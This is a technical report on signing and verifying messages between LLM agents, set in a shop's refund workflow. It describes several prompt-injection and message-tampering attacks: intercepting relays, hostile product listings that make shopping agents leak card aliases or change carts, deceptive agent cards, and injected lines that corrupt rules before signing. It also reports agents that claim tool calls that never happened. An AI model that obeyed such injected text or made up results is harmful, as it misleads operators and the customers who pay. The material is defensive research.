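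A sender can also cover many records with one signature. For example, it can hash 1,024 log entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains, which it signs. Proving that an entry belongs to the signed set then takes only ten other hashes, or 320 bytes.

### Message sizes and growing logs

Longer messages hardly slow signing. McCann's program hashed 100 KB in 31 µs, and when Alshammari and Bahsi increased a signed message from 1 to 64 KiB, verification time did not rise steadily. The evidence attached to a message is often larger than the message. An Ed25519 signature is only 64 bytes, but the signed snapshots in *CONTINUITY* add about 2 KiB for every step in the chain, because each step stores a full copy of the request. Storing only the changes would take less space. The receiving code should check such evidence and keep it out of the model's input, where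 it would use thousands of tokens without giving the model useful information.

Alshammari and Bahsi store a bundle of evidence for each message, typically 4.6 to 6.9 KB. At 5 KB each, a company with 10,000 runs a day and twelve messages per run would store about 600 MB a day, or some 220 GB a year. That much storage is cheap, but checking a year's log of 44 million records from the beginning would take about three hours, since their verifier needs about 0.24 ms per record. A verifier that saved the last point it checked would need to read only the new records, which would take about half a minute per day of logs.

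Someone also has to know what a log entry means. In one of Alshammari and Bahsi's tests, the software refused 60 operations but had already logged ten of them. Anyone who counted log entries as accepted requests would wrongly include those ten.

### Expired certificates and wrong clocks

Benchmarks time machines, so the estimates of staff effort below are illustrations with assumed numbers.

The company with 200 agents and monthly keys replaces 2,400 keys a year, which takes 400 hours by hand at ten minutes each. A program can do it in seconds, but then every agent depends on that program. With one-hour certificates, all 200 agents stop within an hour of the certificate authority failing. Three-hour certificates that agents replace every hour give the staff at least two hours to repair it before any agent stops.

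Operators are tempted to avoid replacing keys because a mistake stops genuine traffic at once, while an old key causes no visible trouble. Microsoft had left its old keys in place for this reason before the Storm-0558 intrusion. An alarm should therefore report the age of every key and certificate to a named employee well before it expires.

Clock failures are harder to notice. A computer whose clock gains 20 seconds in every million gains about 1.7 seconds a day if it stops synchronising. If receivers allow a difference of 300 seconds, they accept that agent's messages for almost six months, then reject them all because the timestamps are too far in the future. Alshammari and Bahsi's verifier allows only 60 seconds between a grant of authority and the log's timestamp, a limit that a clock gaining time at that rate would reach in five weeks. The clock on a virtual machine restarted from an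 old snapshot can be hours wrong immediately. Raising an alarm when a clock is five seconds out is easier than searching for the cause after receivers start rejecting messages.

### Software that disagrees, and new partners

Two programs can follow the same standard and still reject each other's signatures. Chowdhury found that the draft standard his server uses omits a pair of quotation marks from the printed text to be signed, although its own sample signature verifies only with them. A developer who copied the printed text exactly would produce signatures that every correct receiver rejects.

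Upgrades cause the same trouble between versions. After Alshammari and Bahsi changed their verifier to require a signed reference to the earlier message, it refused all 50 test claims in the old format, as they intended. A company making such a change should upgrade the senders first and accept both formats until a fixed date. Until then, attackers can still exploit the weakness that the new format removes.

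Verifiers also need testing with malformed messages. In another experiment, Alshammari and Bahsi sent their verifier 400 damaged inputs, and 280 caused an unhandled error instead of a refusal. After a small fix, it refused all 400. In a queue, an unhandled error can delay the genuine requests behind it, because the queue may deliver the same message again after each crash.

These problems recur with each new partner. Before the parcel carrier's agent can exchange signed messages with the shop, the two companies have to confirm each other's domains or keys, agree on the signed fields and time limits, exchange test messages, and share a phone number in case one of them has to withdraw a key. Their software may also be incompatible. The two DIDComm libraries that Dinh-Tuan and colleagues used each supported only one version of the protocol, so a partner on the other version would need different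 software.

A stolen key can create work long after the theft. McCann's package system cannot revoke a publisher's key, so staff would have to find and remove every affected package themselves.

### Genuine messages refused

All these faults make a receiver refuse a message it should have accepted. Even a low rate of wrongful refusals adds up when a run depends on many messages. With twelve messages per run and one wrongful refusal in every 1,000 messages, about 1.2% of runs fail. For 10,000 runs a day, that is about 120 failures. If each takes an employee five minutes to resolve, the company needs ten hours of work a day, more than one full-time job. At one wrongful refusal in 10,000 messages, the work falls to one hour a day.

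Automatic recovery can remove much of this, because the support agent can replace expired requests without a person's help. A person does need to investigate a bad signature, since the cause could be a software fault or an attack. Refusals that suddenly begin for one sender just after an upgrade or a key change probably have an innocent cause, but the shop should confirm that with the sender before accepting anything.

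An employee facing a hundred refused refunds may switch the check off, much as OpenClaw's ngrok option switched off the check on Twilio's signatures. The shop needs a slower procedure for such days, in which the check stays on and an employee looks up the order, calls the customer if necessary and pays the refund by hand.

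## How far signing reduces successful attacks

How many attacks signing stops depends on where the attacker gets in. In experiments published in 2026, signatures caught every altered message between agents, but they did not stop an attacker who fed false text to an agent before it signed, or who could sign with the agent's key. Signing adds less than a tenth of a second to a refund, a delay the shop can easily accept.

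### Attacks on unsigned messages

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, measured what an attacker can do on an unsecured link. They placed a hostile language model between one agent and the rest of the system. This model read each message on its way to the agent, judged how well its earlier attempts had worked, and sent a new instruction suited to the agent's role. It had no access to the other agents, their tools or the links between them.

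He et al. tested attacks with two goals. The first was to make the system produce a particular result. On multiple-choice science questions, this meant shifting the answer by four letters, so that A became E. On programming tasks, it meant adding a function that scans the names of the user's files. The second was to make the system refuse to help. They tried both goals on four sets of tasks, in two software frameworks and with four arrangements of agents, 64 combinations in all. The attacks' success rate ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%.

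The lamp shop's agents form a chain, in which each agent hears only from the one before it. Attacks on chains succeeded at least 77.4% of the time in every test. Agents that could discuss an answer sometimes caught a wrong one. When three agents in one framework debated biology questions, an attacker who intercepted messages to the second agent changed the answer in 43.9% of cases. Intercepting messages to the third agent, which spoke last, raised this to 95.3%.

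He and colleagues also attacked two complete applications that write software. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, the attacker's function appeared in 75.7% to 100% of tasks. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but it worked in 45.4% to 69.3% of tasks through the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, which seems to have left the first two agents little room to pass on a false instruction.

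In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to alter messages in ways a checker would miss. The model learned to spread an attack over several rounds of conversation and to leave messages alone when a change would look suspicious. Each altered message had to stay close to the original on two measures of similarity. The attack succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases across six sets of tasks and three arrangements of agents. A copy of Llama-3.1-70B, the model that also ran the agents, checked the messages for tampering and missed most of the changes. The attack's stealth score, which reflects how often this checker did not flag a message, ranged from 67.5% to 82.6%.

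The success rates may overstate how effective the attack is, because the attacking model chose its own goal for each task and succeeded if that goal appeared in the final output. An attacker who needs one specific result, such as a refund to a particular card, has less freedom to choose an easy goal.

A signature check doesn't depend on how suspicious a change looks. Changing "85.00" to "850.00" adds one character and would barely affect a similarity score, but the signature no longer verifies. The attackers in both experiments held no agent's key, so a receiver that verified signatures would have rejected their messages.

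Both teams used models from 2024. *LivePI* (2026) tested newer models against instructions hidden in ordinary content. Instructions posted in a group chat worked on every model, though the test had only four such cases. Instructions in local documents worked in 50% of cases on GLM-5 and never on Claude Opus 4.6. A better model therefore lowers the risk in some places, but not reliably enough to replace checking who sent the message.

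### Signing in a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often attacks succeeded before and after adding signatures to a system of six agents that analyse financial documents. The attacker controls some of the text the agents read, such as a user's question, a retrieved document or a database record, but doesn't control any agent. Paul and Nandy devised 14 attacks in four groups and wrote 50 texts for each. They ran them on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and report the highest success rate among the three.

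In their signing defence, every message carries a signature and a provenance record listing the agent that wrote it, the task it belongs to and everyone who contributed to it earlier. Receivers verify the signature and quarantine unsigned messages. The table compares this defence with three others, each used alone and then all together. The last column is an average of the group rates, weighted by the number of attacks in each group.

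| Defence | User input (3 attacks) | Tool outputs (4) | Messages between agents (4) | Orchestrator's coordination (3) | All 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| Signing with provenance records | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21% |
| Filtering text at each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Tool access limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26% |
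| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 22% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Signing cut successful attacks through messages between agents by 91%. It made no difference to attacks through user input or tool outputs, because the hostile text reaches an agent without passing through a signed message. Over all 14 attacks, signing reduced the average success rate by about a third, slightly less than filtering did. Paul and Nandy report an average success rate of 4.2% with all four defences together, but their rates for each group of attacks give an average of 3.2%. The same calculation reproduces their starting rate of 31.2%, so one of the later figures is probably wrong.

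The fall from 31% to 2.8% is a surprisingly large effect for a signature. In these attacks, an agent that has read hostile text passes instructions on in its own output, floods the receiver with long text, imitates the format of system messages, or asks for work outside its assigned path. The agent is genuine, so its software would sign these messages like any others. Paul and Nandy's explanation is that injected instructions can't forge a valid signature, but the attacker doesn't need a forgery if the agent signs the instructions itself.

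Much of the effect may therefore come from rules about a request's origin. For example, a receiver could refuse a request if its provenance record shows that it came from outside the planned route. The signature would still be needed, because a relay could rewrite an unsigned record. But Paul and Nandy don't describe the rules their receivers applied, and they didn't test signatures without provenance records.

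They also don't explain all of the drop in this group's average success rate. They claim that signing prevents three of the four attacks but don't mention the fourth, a flood of long text, which succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left the flood's success rate unchanged, the average would be 7%, not 2.8%, so the defence must have made the flood less successful too.

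The study also doesn't report how many legitimate tasks the agents completed with signing switched on, so a defence that quarantined many honest messages would still score well in the table. For the shop, the study is reasonable evidence that signatures help when combined with origin rules, but weak evidence of how much they help alone.

### The same message with and without a signature

Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the signature by running the same system with and without one. They used invented office requests whose answers a program can check exactly. One request covers three settings: administrator rights, a security review and a supplier's remote access. Under its two binding rules, anyone who gets administrator rights must have a security review, and if there is a review, the supplier's access must be off. The request also includes the team's wish for administrator rights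 and supplier access. If a rule is lost on the way, the system can grant these wishes by breaking it.

The orchestrator reads the request and writes a handoff for the other agents. Two workers propose values for different settings, and a merger combines the proposals into a decision. Chen and colleagues compared five forms of handoff:

- free text;
- structured JSON;
- structured JSON, with another model checking the decision;
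- an unsigned list of rules, with code checking the decision;
- the same list with a signature.

Each entry in the lists contains a sentence quoted word for word from the request and a condition that code can test. If a check finds a broken rule, the merger gets one chance to correct the decision before the system refuses to act. A sixth version used a signed list of the correct rules to show what would happen if the orchestrator made no mistakes.

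Each version ran on 48 requests under five conditions with the model Qwen3-8B, for 1,440 runs across all versions. The conditions were no interference, a well-meaning relay that shortened the handoff, and three attacks. In the tampering attack, a relay rewrote one rule, for instance by turning "must" into "should ideally, but this is only advisory", and left any signature unchanged. In the tool-output attack, a worker received a false notice that the requester had changed the rule. In the merger attack, the merger received a note calling the rule advisory. The table shows how often the system acted on a decision that broke a rule.

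| Handoff | No interference | Shortened | Tampering | False notice to a worker | False note to the merger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| JSON, checked by a model | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned list, checked by code | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed list, checked by code | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
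| Signed list with the correct rules | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The signature made a difference only under tampering, when it led the receivers to refuse the altered list. Without it, the code compared the decision with the attacker's version of the rule and approved the decision. Chen and colleagues treat this result as a test of their software rather than a discovery, since any correct signature scheme detects a changed byte.

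The experiments used an HMAC with a single key. Chen and colleagues later repeated the receivers' checks on the stored lists with Ed25519 and got the same verdict in all 832 cases. They also changed single bytes in 900 copies and signed 600 lists with another agent's key, and the check rejected every one.

### Signing compared with checking in code

Chen and colleagues found that signed lists reduced broken rules under attack from 69.4% with JSON to 9.0%, averaged over the three attacks. The unsigned list averaged 35.4%, so about 34 of the 60 percentage points came from the list and the code that checks it, and about 26 came from the signature. The signature's share comes entirely from the tampering attack, so it would be much smaller in a system where tampering is rare.

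Qwen3-8B broke a rule in 56.2% of runs with JSON when nobody was attacking, and the two false notices hardly changed that. So in those columns, the code was mostly catching a small model's ordinary mistakes. It blocked bad decisions but didn't lead the model to make better ones. With no interference, the system completed 43.8% of requests correctly with either JSON or signed lists.

The signature's effect is clearer in three other models, because without an attacker two of them rarely broke a rule and the third never did. The table shows how often each system acted on a decision that broke a rule.

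| Model and number of requests | JSON, no attack | Signed list, no attack | JSON, tampering | Unsigned list, tampering | Signed list, tampering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, 48 | 56.2% | 14.6% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 36 | 2.8% | 11.1% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| gemma-4-12b, 36 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna, 12 | 0.0% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

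With these three models, signed lists did slightly worse than JSON when nobody interfered. The orchestrator sometimes turned a sentence into the wrong condition, and the code then enforced it. Each difference is only a few requests, and Chen and colleagues didn't test them for significance. The drop in completed requests was larger. On gpt-oss-20b, the system completed 97.2% of requests correctly with JSON and 63.9% with signed lists, mainly because the orchestrator failed to produce a usable list for 8 of the 36 requests. On gemma-4-12b, completions fell from 91.7% to 77.8%.

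The failures come from asking a model to translate sentences into conditions. The shop can avoid most of them because its refund request already has fixed fields for the order, amount and payee, which the support agent's code can sign directly.

Using a model to check decisions gave little protection against tampering, because the checker read the altered rule too. On gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate was 83.3% with the checker, the same as with JSON alone.

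Signing uses almost no tokens, since code computes the signature. Averaged over all five conditions on Qwen3-8B, the system used 1.25 times as many tokens with signed lists as with JSON, and 1.18 times as many with unsigned lists. The 1.25 figure is hard to apply to a real deployment because it includes a second model that checked every decision for research, which raises it, and tampered runs that stopped early, which lower it. A better estimate for normal operation is 1.22, the ratio for unsigned lists when nobody interfered. The extra tokens come from including the list in each agent's prompt and from correcting rejected decisions.

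### When refusing a message stops the work

With all four models, the signed system broke no rules under tampering, but it also completed no requests. With JSON, Qwen3-8B completed 4 of its 48 requests correctly and broke a rule in the other 44.

An attacker with access to the shop's queue can therefore stop refunds without a key, as they could by deleting the requests. But with signatures, the shop can see in its log why refunds stopped, whereas without them it may pay $850 and not notice for weeks.

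The experiment lost all of its work partly because of how it was designed. When a signature failed, the run ended, and no agent asked the orchestrator for another copy. In the shop, the payments agent's server could report the failure to the support agent, which could resend the request. If a fault damaged one message in ten at random, only about one in a hundred would fail twice. An attacker who controls the queue would change both copies, though, so the second copy should take a different route, such as a direct connection between the two servers.

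*MIRROR* sends each message along several routes and compares the copies. It uses hashes without a key, so its security depends entirely on most of the routes being honest. With three routes, an attacker needs to control two. If the sender signed the message, the receiver could check each copy separately and accept any that verifies, so one honest route would be enough.

In both designs, the routes have to fail independently. Three queues under one administrator's account give little protection against someone who has stolen that administrator's password. The MIRROR paper treats whether real systems can supply independent routes as an open question.

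A forged message can also stop legitimate work by causing an agent to reject safe actions. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, planted a false approval in a document that one agent retrieved. The reviewing agent never approved an unsafe action because of it, but it rejected 49.1% of the safe actions that came with the same false approval, even though the system also checked signed tokens and permissions. Those checks could only withhold an action after the reviewer approved it, so they couldn't reverse a wrongful rejection.

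Safin and colleagues then added a model that removed claims of prior approval before the reviewer read the text. Wrongful rejections fell to 7.4%. The reviewer approved 4.2% of the unsafe actions, and the separate permission check blocked all of them. The planted approvals were easy to spot, so a subtler attacker might get more past the filter.

### Instructions injected before signing

Chen and colleagues also attacked the orchestrator before it signed anything, by adding one line to the request it read. The line withdrew a rule, reworded it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The orchestrator's software drops any entry whose quoted sentence doesn't appear in the request, but that check can't stop this attack because the attacker's sentence does appear there.

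The table shows how often the system with signed lists broke a rule, and the effect of extra checks that Chen and colleagues proposed later.

| Model | No attack | Injected line | Injected line, with extra checks | Ordinary requests that the extra checks refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |

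In every run where the signed system broke a rule under this attack, the orchestrator had signed a list with a missing or altered rule. On gpt-oss-20b, the injected line corrupted every list. All the signed lists passed verification because the orchestrator had signed exactly what it wrote. GPT-5.6-luna was just as easy to mislead, and its rate of broken rules rose from 8.3% to 75.0% in a test of only 12 requests.

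Unsigned lists did about as badly, with rates of 41.7%, 80.6% and 100% on the three models in the table. Signed lists did better than unsigned ones on gpt-oss-20b, but the lists were identical in both versions, and Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to random variation in how the later agents responded.

Qwen3-8B seems the most resistant of the three models, but it completed only 20.8% of requests correctly under the attack. Its attack success rate is lower partly because the code blocked decisions that broke the rules the attacker hadn't touched.

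The extra checks run after the orchestrator has written the list and before its software signs it. If any of them fails, the software refuses to sign:

- Every entry must quote a sentence from the request, and its condition must use the settings named there.
- The sentence must come from the user's own text, not from forwarded material.
- The sentence must contain a word of obligation, such as "must" or "only", and nothing that marks it as withdrawn or optional.
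- Every sentence in the request that states an obligation must have a valid entry in the list.
- An entry based on a conditional sentence must cover every setting that the sentence mentions.

Chen and colleagues also propose asking a person to confirm rules that lead to irreversible actions, and storing the results of the checks with the signature. They didn't test either measure.

On recorded runs, the checks blocked all 76 decisions in which the injected line had led the system to break a rule. The requirement that every obligation have an entry caught all 76. The checks gave the same verdicts with or without information about which text came from the user.

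The refusals did less harm than the table suggests. The checks refused 34 of 120 ordinary requests across the three models, but the system would otherwise have completed only five of those correctly. It would have broken a rule in 16 and stopped anyway in 13.

The perfect score against injected lines is a best case. Chen and colleagues took some of the checks' keywords from the attack sentences themselves, and the attacker used three fixed templates without adapting. They point out that an attacker could avoid the listed words. The checks also wouldn't detect an orchestrator that quoted the original sentence correctly but attached a condition with a different permitted value. The ordinary requests contained no forwarded text, so the experiment doesn't show how often the rule about the user's own text would block legitimate requests.

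That omission matters to the shop because nearly every refund starts with forwarded text from a customer. A false sentence in the complaint could change the refund amount before the support agent signs, so its code should take the amount from the shop's order record, not from the model's reading of the complaint.

### When the compromised agent has the signing key

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the attacker never held the key, but Safin and colleagues tested an attacker who did. Their system has a supervisor, a researcher that gathers information, a validator that reviews each proposed action, and an executor that carries it out on a database of email records. The executor requires an HMAC-signed token, valid for one task and one use, and a separate check of the action against a written policy. That check doesn't rely on anything the validator reports.

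Safin and colleagues tested an attack that replaced the validator with a routine that approved every action and could sign a matching token. They ran it on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with each combination of defences.

| Defences in use | Result for the 24 unsafe tasks |
| --- | --- |
| None | The executor carried out all of them |
| Signed tokens only | The same as with no defence |
| Policy check only | The executor carried out none |
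| Signed tokens and policy check | The executor carried out none |

When the attacker had the key, the token proved nothing, and all the protection came from the policy check. A signing service doesn't remove the need for that check, because an attacker who controls an agent may still get signatures from the service.

Tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key and has to forge or reuse one, but Safin and colleagues didn't test that case. They ran this comparison only once, with one model. The complete failure of the undefended system follows from the design, because the attack replaced the validator outright.

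The policy's perfect score needs similar caution because, in the main version, the policy copied the labels that Safin and colleagues later used to score the results. They repeated the full defence with a handwritten policy that listed the permitted actions and the data each could access. It also matched the labels on all 60 tasks, blocking every unsafe one. However, the same team wrote the tasks and both policies. The experiment shows that code can enforce a policy while an agent is compromised, but not how hard it is to write a good policy.

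For refunds, such a policy can be short. The payments agent's server can apply the same limits on amount and payee as the signing service, and check each request against an order database that the support agent can read but not change. A compromised support agent with a valid key could still request $85 for an undamaged lamp, but it couldn't obtain $850 or send the money to a new card.

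## Correctly signed messages that are false or harmful

Signatures and the shop's limits still let through a request to refund $85 for an undamaged lamp.

The support agent can sign a false message without being compromised. The customer may lie, and the agent may sign her story without knowing it is false. Or the agent's call to the parcel carrier may time out, and the model may write "the carrier confirmed the damage" anyway. Ghosh points out that language models sometimes report results of tool calls that never happened, and that a sender can sign a lie with its own key. The signature verifies in each case, as it did when injected text corrupted the orchestrator's rules before signing.

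Additional signatures on a request don't add evidence that its claims are true. By the time the request reaches the payments agent, the help desk has tagged the complaint, the support agent has signed the request, and an issuing service may have signed a delegation chain. The only evidence of damage is still the sentence the customer typed, since nobody else has seen the lamp, but an auditor could easily mistake three valid checks for three confirmations.

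### Product descriptions that steer a signed purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's open standard for purchases made by agents, has the same gap between the signature and the decision behind it. It uses three signed documents called mandates. The user signs an intent, such as "buy a desk lamp", the merchant signs the cart, and the user's wallet signs a payment for that cart. Between the intent and the cart, a shopping agent chooses a product by reading listings that the merchants write.

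Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, added attack text to product listings and ran AP2's unmodified reference software on them. They tested three attacks:

| Attack | What the listing contains | What the agent does | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vault Whisper | An instruction to fetch payment methods for another user's email address | Retrieves a stranger's card details from the wallet | 45 of 50 (90%) |
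| Branded Whisper | An instruction to change the cart | Adds an item, raises a price or redirects the payment | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Selection Whisper | A false claim, for example that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | Recommends the dearer product | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

The card details were an alias such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not a full card number. The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample agents, and the third is for its successor. Louck and colleagues reworded the instructions over three rounds, and Vault Whisper's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, so the table shows what a persistent attacker can achieve.

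Selection Whisper is the hardest to stop because the listing makes a false claim but contains no instruction. Training a model to ignore commands in outside text therefore doesn't help, and the model reasons from the claim as if it were true. The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. It succeeded in 41.1% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 1.2% against Claude Opus 5, which typically offered to check the claim with the merchant or suggested a third product.

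Google's consumer assistant was also vulnerable, depending on how it received the false claim. It rejected the claim in all eight trials in which the researchers pasted it into the chat, but it followed each of the strongest wordings in all 12 trials when it fetched them from a web page. It never changed its recommendation after reading a page without the claim.

AP2's security document says that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. AP2 relies on constraints in the mandates, such as a list of allowed payees or a maximum amount, to limit the damage a misled agent can do. But the sample agent for human-confirmed purchases leaves these constraints empty. When Louck and colleagues applied such constraints to recorded attacks, a payee list blocked all 634 redirected payments and a price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices. Neither stopped the 597 carts with an unrequested add-on, because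 the total had not changed.

### Comparing the cart with what the user saw

The proposed defence, A-VIP, leaves the merchant's text alone and checks the agent's actions in ordinary code:

- For the wallet lookup, the agent no longer supplies an email address. It sends its session identifier, and the wallet returns a single-use token tied to that session's user, the cart and the merchant. A listing can't make the agent name another user.
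- For the cart, the software records every product and price when the agent displays them. It accepts a cart only if each line matches this record, the quantity fits the intent, the lines add up to the total, and the money goes to the merchant that displayed the product.
- If the user set no budget and the agent chose something dearer than the cheapest suitable product, the software asks the user to confirm.

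In the tests, the first two checks stopped Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper without rejecting any legitimate purchase. The cart check rejected none of the 68 carts that Selection Whisper had corrupted, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. The spending rule flagged all 68 for confirmation. Of 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it also flagged all 16 that gave no budget and none of the eight that gave one.

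A-VIP can't detect a merchant who uses false claims to promote the cheapest product or who bundles an unwanted accessory into a single listing. It also can't determine whether the displayed price is fair. The confirmation only helps if the user reads it, and the experiments involved no human subjects, so they don't show how many people would confirm without reading.

A-VIP's secondary layer, a text scanner, was its weakest part. Two models that could see the scanner's verdicts and try again got 79% of the Branded Whisper instructions past it. The scanner also rejected 12% of legitimate listings in a stress test.

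The shop could face a version of Selection Whisper. Suppose its rules allow the support agent to either send a $12 replacement shade or refund $85. A customer can steer the agent to the refund by claiming that the manufacturer no longer makes the shade. The shop's code should look up the shade in the stock database before it allows the refund.

### False claims in authentic agent cards

An agent card is also text that its author controls, and a correct signature shows only who published it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, who counted the deployed cards, sort deceptive card text into ten attack types with three aims:

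- To get chosen, a card can give the orchestrator direct instructions, exaggerate the agent's performance, or tell an automated reviewer to approve it.
- To misrepresent the agent, a card can advertise false skills, skills that become dangerous in combination, or skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose.
- To escape detection, a card can use lookalike characters, bury an instruction in long harmless text, point to a misleading address, or omit and contradict its own details.

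The paper's validator, SECCARD, first checks that a card has the required fields. It then scores the card with fixed rules, and a separate language model labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. This judge has no tools or memory, so an instruction that fools it can only change the label. The paper reports detection rates only for the judge, not for the fixed rules.

In the first test, the researchers took 60 benign cards from real websites and made ten altered copies of each, one for each attack type. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, SECCARD caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the originals (1.7%). Because there were only 60 originals, the true false alarm rate could be several times higher.

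Nine judges given the same instructions caught between 25.8% (Mistral Nemo) and 92.3% (GPT-5.5) of 260 deceptive cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows four of these judges' results on the 310 real cards, 28 of which human reviewers had labelled suspicious or malicious.

| Judge | Bad cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards flagged (of 282) | Share of flagged cards that were bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
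| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% |
| Phi-4 | 28 | 131 | 18% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 missed nothing, but they flagged nearly half of all honest agents, which would make them useless for automatic admission. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite looks best on honest agents, but it caught only 68.8% of the 600 altered cards. A company choosing a judge therefore needs to test it on both honest agents and altered cards.

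The attackers in these tests didn't see the judge's verdicts or adapt to them, and the study didn't measure how often the deceptive cards would have fooled a real orchestrator. An agent can also publish an honest card and then misbehave.

The shop has little need for SECCARD with its parcel carrier, because their contract already specifies which agent to contact. SECCARD is more useful when an orchestrator picks unfamiliar agents from a catalogue. GPT-5.5 took about 4.5 seconds to check each card, which is acceptable because the shop can store the result with a hash of the card and repeat the check only when the card changes.

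### Evidence that the sender cannot write

SECCARD can flag a suspicious claim but can't determine whether it is true. Ghosh's proof-carrying messages (PCM) address this by requiring evidence from a party other than the agent making the claim. PCM's order of checks resembles the payments agent's.

Suppose the support agent tells the payments agent that the shop's manager approved the $85 refund. Under PCM, the message would come about like this:

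1. Before the support agent calls a tool, it asks a signing service that it can't control. The service records the proposed call in an append-only log. Because refunds need a person's approval, it also asks the manager and records her answer.
2. Important tool calls run in a separate program, the executor, which reports the result directly to the signing service. If the support agent runs a tool itself, the service marks the result as the agent's own report.
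3. The support agent writes its message and attaches the log records that support each claim. The service supplies a short list of hashes showing that each record is in the log.
4. The service signs the whole message in the support agent's name. The agent never holds a key.
5. The payments agent's server checks the signature and the hashes without contacting anyone. It confirms that the records come from the support agent's own run and compares them with the claims.

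Each claim then gets one of three results:

- Proven means that a record written by someone other than the agent shows what the claim states.
- Unproven means that the claim has no evidence, that its only evidence is the agent's own report, or that the code can't decide.
- Failed means that the claim is malformed, that its evidence doesn't verify, or that the attached records don't support it.

A failed claim causes the server to reject the whole message. An unproven claim leads only to the middle verdict, "accept-unproven".

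A claim of approval must link the records of the proposed call, the request to the manager and her answer, because agents name their own calls. The support agent could label a harmless file read "refund-4417-approved", get the manager to approve the read, and then cite her approval as if it covered the refund. An early draft of PCM accepted such claims. In a related attack found by the benchmark, a sender used approval for a $5 refund to request $50. A claim can now state that the approval covers this exact request, and the verifier compares the request with what was approved.

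The manager can also approve a limit in advance, such as refunds of up to $100 on order 4417 for one hour. In the delegation token described earlier, the $100 limit would be ordinary text. PCM puts it in a typed field that the receiver's code checks, and an agent that passes the authority on can narrow it but not widen it.

The first version of PCM supports only four kinds of claim: that a person approved something, that a test command passed, that the agent reached a host, and that it wrote a file. None of these can establish that a lamp is broken. The log could prove that the support agent contacted carrier.example, but not what the carrier replied. The manager's approval is the closest evidence, but she may have believed the same false complaint.

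### A benchmark of 712 lies

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages generated from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of these, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, altered records, replays and widened permissions. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. The table compares these results with those of models of six existing protocols.

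| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | What it mainly catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A2A with a signed agent card | 712 | Nothing |
| uAgents, an agent framework with signed messages | 702 | Replays to a different receiver |
| HTTP message signatures with a record of nonces | 682 | 30 of the 50 replays |
| SCITT, a standard for logging signed statements | 550 | Forged or altered evidence |
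| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | 509 | False claims of authority |
| AP2 | 504 | False claims of authority |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP signatures together | 365 | False authority, forged evidence and some replays |
| PCM | 10 | Every kind except outdated evidence |

The table is not a reliable ranking of the protocols, because Ghosh designed PCM, chose the lies and modeled the competing protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. The lies also suit the claims PCM can check. Of the 712 lies, 450 concern tests, hosts or files, which AP2 was never meant to cover. The AP2 model rejected 208 of the other 262, although it rejected 63 of those only because the test messages lacked a value it needed.

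The first version of the protocol accepted 23 of the benchmark's 687 lies. Ghosh fixed the flaws behind 13 of them and tested again on largely the same messages, so new lies from someone else might expose further flaws. Even so, the comparison supports Ghosh's main point that checking the sender's identity does almost nothing against a sender who lies.

PCM missed two of the four targets that Ghosh had set in advance. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, but PCM proved 76 of 78 (97%). The two claims it failed to prove were about web requests that a server had answered with "404 not found". In both cases the agent had reached the host, but the log recorded the call as an error, so PCM rejected an honest message.

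All ten accepted lies relied on evidence that was genuine but out of date. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had failed. In the other five, the sender cited the contents of a file that had since changed. PCM proves that something happened, but the sender chooses which records to show and can leave out later ones.

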